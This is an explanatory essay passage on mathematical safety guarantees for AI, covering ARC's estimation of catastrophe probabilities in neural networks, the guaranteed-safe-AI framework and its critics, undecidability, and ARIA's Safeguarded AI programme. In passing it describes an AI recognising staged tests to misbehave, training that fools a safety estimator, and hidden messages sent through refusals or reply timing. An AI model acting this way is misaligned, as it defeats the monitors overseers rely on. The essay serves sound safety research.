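ARC's strongest results concern networks with random weights, as networks have before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of such a network without running it. They start with statistics of the inputs and use the weights to calculate what these become after each layer. The statistics include the average of each neuron, how much pairs of neurons vary together, and similar measures for groups of three or four. The method in effect assumes that there are no relations among larger groups.

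Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, their method can be faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n when high accuracy is required. The theorem concerns the average error over all random choices of weights and does not limit the error for any particular network.

In experiments on networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, the error was about 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. In June 2026, Hilton, Christiano and Wu offered at least $100,000 in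 prizes for better methods, starting with networks of eight hidden layers (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*).

The method's advantage is greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 runs, with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would most likely have included no such event. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, Hilton reported that methods using a network's internals had outperformed plain sampling on small transformers with one to four layers.

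ARC has similar results for problems that do not involve neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of solutions of random logical formulas, a task closely related to ApproxMC's. ARC's estimates are accurate on average over random formulas, but real formulas are rarely random. ApproxMC's theorem, by contrast, holds for every formula, including one chosen by an adversary, and the only randomness involved is in the program's own random bits.

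Trained networks are not random either, and here ARC has made much less progress. Training can make a few complicated relations among neurons very important, and those are the relations that the method for random networks ignores. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, describes attempts to understand tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a sequence:

- A network with 10 parameters handles sequences of two numbers. A few operations were enough to estimate its error rate at about 1 in 13,000, which would have taken tens of thousands of samples.
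- For a network with 32 parameters, ARC's estimates roughly match the efficiency of sampling.
- For a network with 432 parameters, ARC has no estimate that matches sampling. Its researchers worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do, but most of the others have more complicated connections, and the researchers did not account for the errors in their approximations.

ARC would consider it a "major research breakthrough" to match sampling for the 432-parameter network. Large language models have billions of parameters.

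### One missed correlation

Supporters of the approach need to show only that it could eventually do better than the alternatives, not that it is reliable in every case. Hilton, Christiano and Wu want to know whether a highly intelligent AI would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Testing it on a huge number of inputs may not answer this, because the AI might recognise staged opportunities to misbehave. A worst-case proof would, but the compact proofs become much weaker even on a network with one layer. An estimate based on the weights requires no examples of misbehaviour and does not have to assume that all the unexplained errors add up in the same direction.

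But a single missed correlation can make such an estimate far too low. In ARC's example, three independent conditions give a catastrophe rate of 10^−18. Suppose that one rare kind of input, with a probability of 10^−9, makes all three conditions true at once. Each condition still holds about once in a million runs, so the three million runs used to estimate them would almost certainly show nothing unusual. The true catastrophe rate, however, is about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate. If there is even a 1% chance that such a correlation was missed, the overall probability of a catastrophe is about 10^−11, ten million times the estimate.

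Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own method. Different neurons in a wide random network are only weakly related, so the method can safely ignore many of the terms that describe how they vary together. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so terms in which the same neuron repeats do not become small. When Wu and colleagues removed the two corrections for these terms, making the network wider no longer reduced the error. They knew which terms mattered from a mathematical analysis of random networks, and nobody has a comparable analysis of large trained networks.

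Winer's answer is to break a network into pieces that cannot "conspire", meaning each piece is simple and independent of the others. Analysing neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deception would lie in how they interact. The goal is sensible, but someone still has to establish that the pieces are independent, and a mistake about independence is how the estimate could go wrong in the first place. ARC does not require its estimators to verify the explanations they receive. It argues that if an algorithm produces the explanations during training, a theorem about average accuracy can cover that algorithm too. Such a theorem would provide a real guarantee, but ARC does not yet have one for large trained networks.

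The plan Winer describes adds another difficulty, because it involves training an AI until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Training can lower the estimate by making the AI safer or by creating correlations that the estimator misses. An estimator that is accurate for ordinary networks may therefore fail on networks trained to score well on it. For this reason, Winer says the estimator must be robust against adversaries, which is a much stronger requirement than accuracy on average.

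Researchers also disagree about whether the plan is feasible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argued that one crucial step seemed extremely hard and that nobody knew how to do it. According to a later reply, the plan has become more concrete and no longer appears to need that step. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks. ARC's executive director calls its programme an "ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

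Even without an error bound, an estimate could be useful as a warning. If the estimated probability of a catastrophe is unexpectedly high, engineers can look at which parts of the network are responsible and try to construct an input that triggers the failure. Finding one would confirm the danger, even if the estimate was flawed. A low estimate can't be confirmed this way, because the search for a catastrophic input could also fail if the searchers overlooked the same correlation that the estimate left out.

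## The dispute over guarantees for AI acting in the world

Whether an AI's output is catastrophic usually depends on what happens after it leaves the computer. A command to move a robot's arm is harmless in an empty room but can kill someone standing next to the robot. A proof that an AI agent does no harm therefore requires a world model, a model of the environment in which the agent acts. Some researchers want to require such proofs before anyone runs powerful AI. Their critics doubt that anyone can build world models good enough for the proofs to mean much.

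### Putting proofs between AI and the world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proofs are the only way to be sure of controlling an AI far more intelligent than people, because however intelligent it is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". They want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program meets certain specifications. Other dangerous equipment, such as drones and machines that make DNA to order, would also need a proof of safety before it could operate.

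Tegmark and Omohundro consider today's large neural networks too messy to verify. They propose that AI instead discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary programs with proofs attached. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple program can check the proof. They mention a checker of only 300 lines for a proof system called Metamath.

An AI cannot make a theorem false, but it may be able to exploit a false assumption, as Govindavajhala and Appel did when they used flipped bits to take control of a Java virtual machine. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving an incorrect theorem, but in 2026 AI models produced invalid proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. A smaller or verified checker makes it much harder to get an invalid proof accepted, but it does not help with false assumptions about the world.

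### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the seventeen authors of a more graded proposal. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

- The world model describes what could happen as a result of each output of the AI.
- The safety specification states which of these effects are acceptable.
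- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can examine each of its outputs instead. The guarantee does not have to be a proof that harm is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of what they provide:

| Level | What the verifier provides |
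|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Results of tests, either improvised (1) or standardised (2) |
| 3 | Results of tests that a program generates at random from templates |
| 4–5 | An automated search for inputs that cause failures, which at level 5 also uses the AI's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever, which at level 7 starts where failures seem most likely |
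| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a given time |
| 9 | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They consider level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. Suppose exactly one of an AI's 2^100 possible inputs leads to a catastrophe. A level 6 verifier that never repeats an input will eventually find the bad one, but at a billion inputs per second this could take 40 trillion years, and until then the search would have found no catastrophes. A level 8 verifier would at least show how small a fraction of the inputs it had checked.

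World models are also ranked. Learned simulators that nobody can inspect are near the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, followed by models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. At the top, no world model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world. "The AI never outputs this command" is an example, because it concerns only the output, not its effects. Specifications are ranked from having none to having a complete account of everything people might want in every situation.

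### What the Mars lander's proof covered

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, compares them with the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. They had no proof that the lander would reach the ground safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so proofs that eliminated every software failure would lower the failure rate only to about 40%. McCarthy had similarly distinguished between a program that gives the right landing clearances and aircraft that land safely.

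Dickson concluded that guarantees may at best cover rough approximations of an AI's behaviour in the physical world, and only over short periods, but advocates seemed to promise a failure rate of 0%.

Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, answered Dickson and others in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann rejects the choice between complete certainty and mere estimates. A yes-or-no proof can show that two subsystems never run at the same time, and a proved bound can show that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. A convergence proof is weaker because it shows that an estimate approaches the right value with more computation, but not that the current estimate is close.

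Dickson's complaint therefore fits the 2023 paper better than the 2024 one. But Dickson also pointed out that a modest bound is of little use against an adversary. If a DNA machine has a 1% chance of making a dangerous sequence on each request, someone who can send 100 independent requests has a 63% chance of getting one. A bound of 10^−12 would be valuable, provided it also holds for requests an adversary has chosen.

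### Models that allow more than can happen

Dickson thought a bound like that would require impossibly detailed simulations. To predict precisely how a new virus affects a person, one would have to simulate the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of an especially simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. One would also have to measure the body's starting state. Mapping about a millionth of one human brain took Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

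Ammann answers that a world model does not have to be precise, as long as it is a sound overapproximation. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is less informative than one that gives the exact value, but it can still be right.

Ammann proposes checking only whether the virus can enter a human cell. That means examining each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, in a tiny patch of membrane. If no combination lets the virus in, it cannot infect anyone, so nobody has to simulate a body. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It depends on accurate predictions of how proteins interact, and it covers only one kind of harm. Dickson mentions another, in which somebody inserts a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

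The method works better for simple physical hazards. Suppose a robot needs half a second to stop and travels at most 0.25 metres while stopping. If people never move faster than 2 metres per second, a person covers at most 1 metre in that time. A robot that starts to brake whenever somebody comes within 1.25 metres will therefore stop before it touches them. The proof requires no prediction of where people will go or why. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people this way, allowing them any behaviour from a stated set.

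Such a set is much harder to find for how people think. A reader asked Ammann how to construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. If the model allows every reaction a text might provoke, hardly any text is provably safe, but if it leaves some out, someone has to show that they cannot occur.

Another reader suggested limiting how much information an AI can convey. This builds on Ammann's defence against hidden messages, which requires a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so it sends at most one bit per question. But 20 questions allow more than a million patterns of answers and refusals, and nobody knows how many bits are enough to manipulate a person. An AI might also send extra bits through the time it takes to reply. And many useful tasks, such as writing a letter, have no single correct answer.

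Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Ammann thinks it is better suited to electricity grids and supply chains, where the relevant science is well understood.

### An untrusted AI with a trusted backup

Ammann also relies on safeguards that limit the damage if the world model is wrong. A monitor can compare what happens with what the model allows, and hand control to a simpler, more cautious controller when the two don't match. In one such design, the verifier only has to check, over the next step or two, that the backup controller could still recover, instead of proving that the AI will stay safe indefinitely.

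The tank from the section on margins can illustrate a simplified version. Its deviation x must stay within 10 degrees despite disturbances of up to 0.5 per step. The tank's original controller can serve as the backup because it can take over safely from any deviation within 10 degrees.

Now let an AI choose how much to change the temperature. If it proposes a change of u, a small program first checks that

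|x + u| + 0.5 ≤ 10.

If this holds, the change goes ahead; otherwise the backup acts. When the deviation is 8, for example, the AI may raise it by 1 but not by 2, because a disturbance could then take it to 10.5. By induction, the deviation never exceeds 10, whatever the AI proposes.

This partly addresses an objection from Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool. He argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but the proof about the tank does not depend on the AI's weights. The proof also partly addresses Dickson's point about short periods, since each check covers only one step but every step ends in a state from which the next one can be made safe.

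The design requires a working backup, but a backup can't help after some actions, such as an AI publishing a secret. A monitor can also detect a problem too late. If the deviation is 9.5 and an unexpected disturbance of 3 arrives, the deviation will already be 12.5 when the monitor detects that the model was wrong.

In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional, so monitoring is useful for checking whether its conditions still hold. The remark is fairer as a criticism of anyone who advertises the guarantee without mentioning the conditions.

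### Knowing that a world model is sound

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have people study the threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage, because other people can then challenge them. But different approaches do not need the same assumptions. Engineers who test a system where people will use it must assume that conditions will stay similar, but do not have to describe them mathematically.

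A single observation can show that a world model is unsound, if something happens that the model does not allow. Observations can also give very strong evidence that a model is sound, but they cannot prove it, for the reason Fetzer gave about computers. The upper limit on people's speed in the robot's model, 2 metres per second, is clearly wrong, since people can run faster. The fastest sprinters reach about 12, so 13 would be a much safer assumption. But the robot would then have to brake whenever somebody came within 6.75 metres, and in a busy building it would hardly ever move.

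Engineers thus have to trade soundness against usefulness. A model in which anything can happen is sound, but nobody can use it to prove that an action is safe. Hatfield-Dodds considers it laughable to claim that sound models can be precise enough to be useful. This dismissal is too sweeping, since the tank and the robot are very simple counterexamples, but it is more convincing for AI systems that talk to people or work in many different settings.

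Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest allowing for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, an AI proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 10^−6, this is 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. The formula requires that ε remain a valid limit at each step, given that the model has been right so far. That is hard to justify for a capable agent, which may favour situations where the model is wrong when looking for the most effective plan, because there it can do things the model wrongly treats as safe or impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations.

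They are more optimistic about guarantees for AI systems that could threaten humanity. Such a system would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so they think it reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This does not quite follow, because a verifier's model has to cover every harmful plan, while an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work. The AI's understanding may also be in a form that people cannot audit.

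Dickson raises the more practical problem of how anyone can tell that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures to tie a proof to a particular system, together with tamper-resistant hardware. These methods would make it harder to substitute another machine, but people would still have to trust the hardware. The problem is greater for a chatbot on the internet, whose users never see the machine.

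### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier needs a definition of what to prevent. Dalrymple and colleagues describe harm as a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice is harmful can also depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A specification could instead require only that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

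A specification can often refer to something that usually accompanies harm and is easier to measure, but an AI can then meet the specification without serving its purpose. If a care robot's specification requires only that a patient never fall, the robot can satisfy it by never letting the patient out of bed. The program that was supposed to sort two numbers, and overwrote both with zero, also met its specification without serving its purpose.

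Ammann proposes specifying forbidden states for each application instead of defining harm in general. Electricity grid operators, for instance, can list conditions that would damage equipment or cut off customers. Vagueness is less of a problem here because they can forbid the borderline cases as well. That approach does not work for conversation, where a specification that forbade everything potentially misleading would rule out almost everything. As Dickson notes, even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context.

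The argument about DNA machines shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds understood Tegmark and Omohundro to be asking for a proof that each DNA sequence is safe for people, and compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. In a comment on Ammann's replies, Omohundro denied having proposed this. In his proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would establish only that the machine cannot make any others.

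Tegmark and Omohundro did make the stronger claim that Hatfield-Dodds attributed to them. They wrote that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs "provably safe for humans". The later version is much more realistic, because people can prove that the control program correctly compares each requested sequence with the list. But the proof does not show that the sequences on the list are harmless, so people still have to rely on the board's judgement for that.

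### What undecidability rules out

Some critics argue that verifying a general AI is mathematically impossible. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starts from the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. A similar result for safety follows:

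1. Take any program P and any input w.
2. Write a new program that runs P on w, discards the output, and then issues a forbidden command.
3. The new program issues the forbidden command exactly if P stops on w.
4. A verifier that could always tell whether a program ever issues a forbidden command would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or none do. Gumbau Mezquita adds that, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any suitable formal system cannot prove some true statements, including some about safety.

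Real computers have limited memory. In 2025, Melo and colleagues argued that the difficulty disappears if AI systems are finite and always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies with a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every safety claim, whether the claim holds on finite machines of every possible size. A verifier could check every case for one fixed finite system, but this may take impossibly long.

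These theorems are correct, but they are about verifiers that must give the right answer for every program or every claim. Engineers can instead use a verifier that sometimes reaches no answer, and reject any system it does not approve. This rules out some safe designs, but the approved ones will still meet the specification. A program that returns the larger of two numbers has an exact proof of correctness for infinitely many inputs, even though no verifier can handle all programs.

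Engineers can also change the design. If they add a filter after the program in step 2 to remove every forbidden command, the complete system never emits one, whether or not P stops, and the proof needs to examine only the filter. When Hatfield-Dodds remarked that reality is complicated, Omohundro replied that engineers do not have to analyse whatever system they find, because they can design one they are able to verify. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that make their circuits behave predictably. Omohundro was not discussing undecidability, but the reply applies there too.

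The 2026 paper extends its argument to AI that rewrites itself. In general, no algorithm can determine in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to remain safe, but acknowledges that the theorem may not apply if engineers restrict which changes are allowed. If an agent can rewrite everything except the filter, its behaviour can keep changing forever, and people can still prove that no forbidden command gets through. The broad conclusion is therefore wrong for this kind of property, though the restriction may limit the agent's ability to improve.

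Another of the paper's theorems is that, for any verifier that checks an AI's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, one can construct a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. Gumbau Mezquita applies it to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many cases. But a verifier can prove a property from the program's text without inspecting cases one by one.

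The paper also argues that a supervisor for a general AI must be a general AI too, and so needs its own supervisor. That may be true of a supervisor that has to predict everything the AI will do, but a filter only has to recognise forbidden commands.

Undecidability is therefore a good reason not to expect a universal safety test, but people can still prove useful properties of systems designed to make such proofs possible. Properties such as "the AI never manipulates anyone" are out of reach because nobody has a precise specification of manipulation or a sound and useful model of the people involved, not because of undecidability.

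### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

Hatfield-Dodds also called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant thought this was unfair, because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several projects were under way. Many of them belonged to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's first author, launched the programme to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. If it succeeded, ARIA hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which check its outputs before they can affect the world.

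ARIA has since changed those plans. In November 2025 it abandoned a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

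Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for example by producing verified software that attackers cannot easily break. Ammann had already argued in the earlier replies to critics that secure infrastructure would limit what a rogue AI could do. Greater resilience is a sensible aim, but it would protect other systems from AI without guaranteeing how an AI agent will behave.

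The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, details the results of one project. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the chains, and identified promising uses for AI. It was still working with companies to build and test the AI systems. Neither the page nor the thesis describes an AI agent already working under a proved safety guarantee. The thesis cites an older American project in which verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. That is good evidence for verified software, but not for the world models an AI agent needs.

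In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its research into seven new areas, called opportunity spaces. The area that Dalrymple (2023) set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* became part of one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA stated that its remit continued in full and that no active funding was affected, and promised in its announcement, *Opportunity spaces*, that every existing project would go on as planned. The earlier decisions to drop specialised AI and concentrate on cybersecurity changed the programme far more. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

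Dickson had predicted that AI would help much more with proofs than with world models and specifications. Progress on proofs has since been very fast, as the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Ammann now expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will increasingly rest on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The new tools are supposed to help people examine these, for instance by finding surprising cases that a specification allows.

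### Properties within reach and out of reach

Proofs about agents have the best prospects when the property concerns an interface that engineers control or a physical quantity they can measure. Each of the following is possible only as a conditional guarantee, since the hardware and the rest of the trusted base must also work:

- An interface never emits a command from a fixed list of forbidden ones.
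- A DNA machine's control program never starts making a sequence that is not on the approved list.
- A computer gives nobody access through its designed digital channels without valid credentials.
- A temperature stays within its limits, whatever an AI proposes, as long as disturbances stay below a stated size and the backup controller works.
- A robot is never moving when it touches a person, as long as nobody moves faster than a stated speed.
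- An agent never installs a change to its own code unless a proof checker has accepted a proof about that change.

The properties that people most want from a general-purpose AI are often about its effects on other people, or about what it is trying to achieve. Nobody has proved any of these for such a system in realistic conditions:

- People who talk to the AI are not manipulated.
- The AI never gives advice that turns out to be harmful.
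- A sequence of individually permitted commands never adds up to a disaster.
- A newly designed DNA sequence is harmless to everyone who might come into contact with it.
- The AI has no hidden goals that it would pursue if it had the opportunity.
- The AI's specification covers everything that the people affected by it care about.
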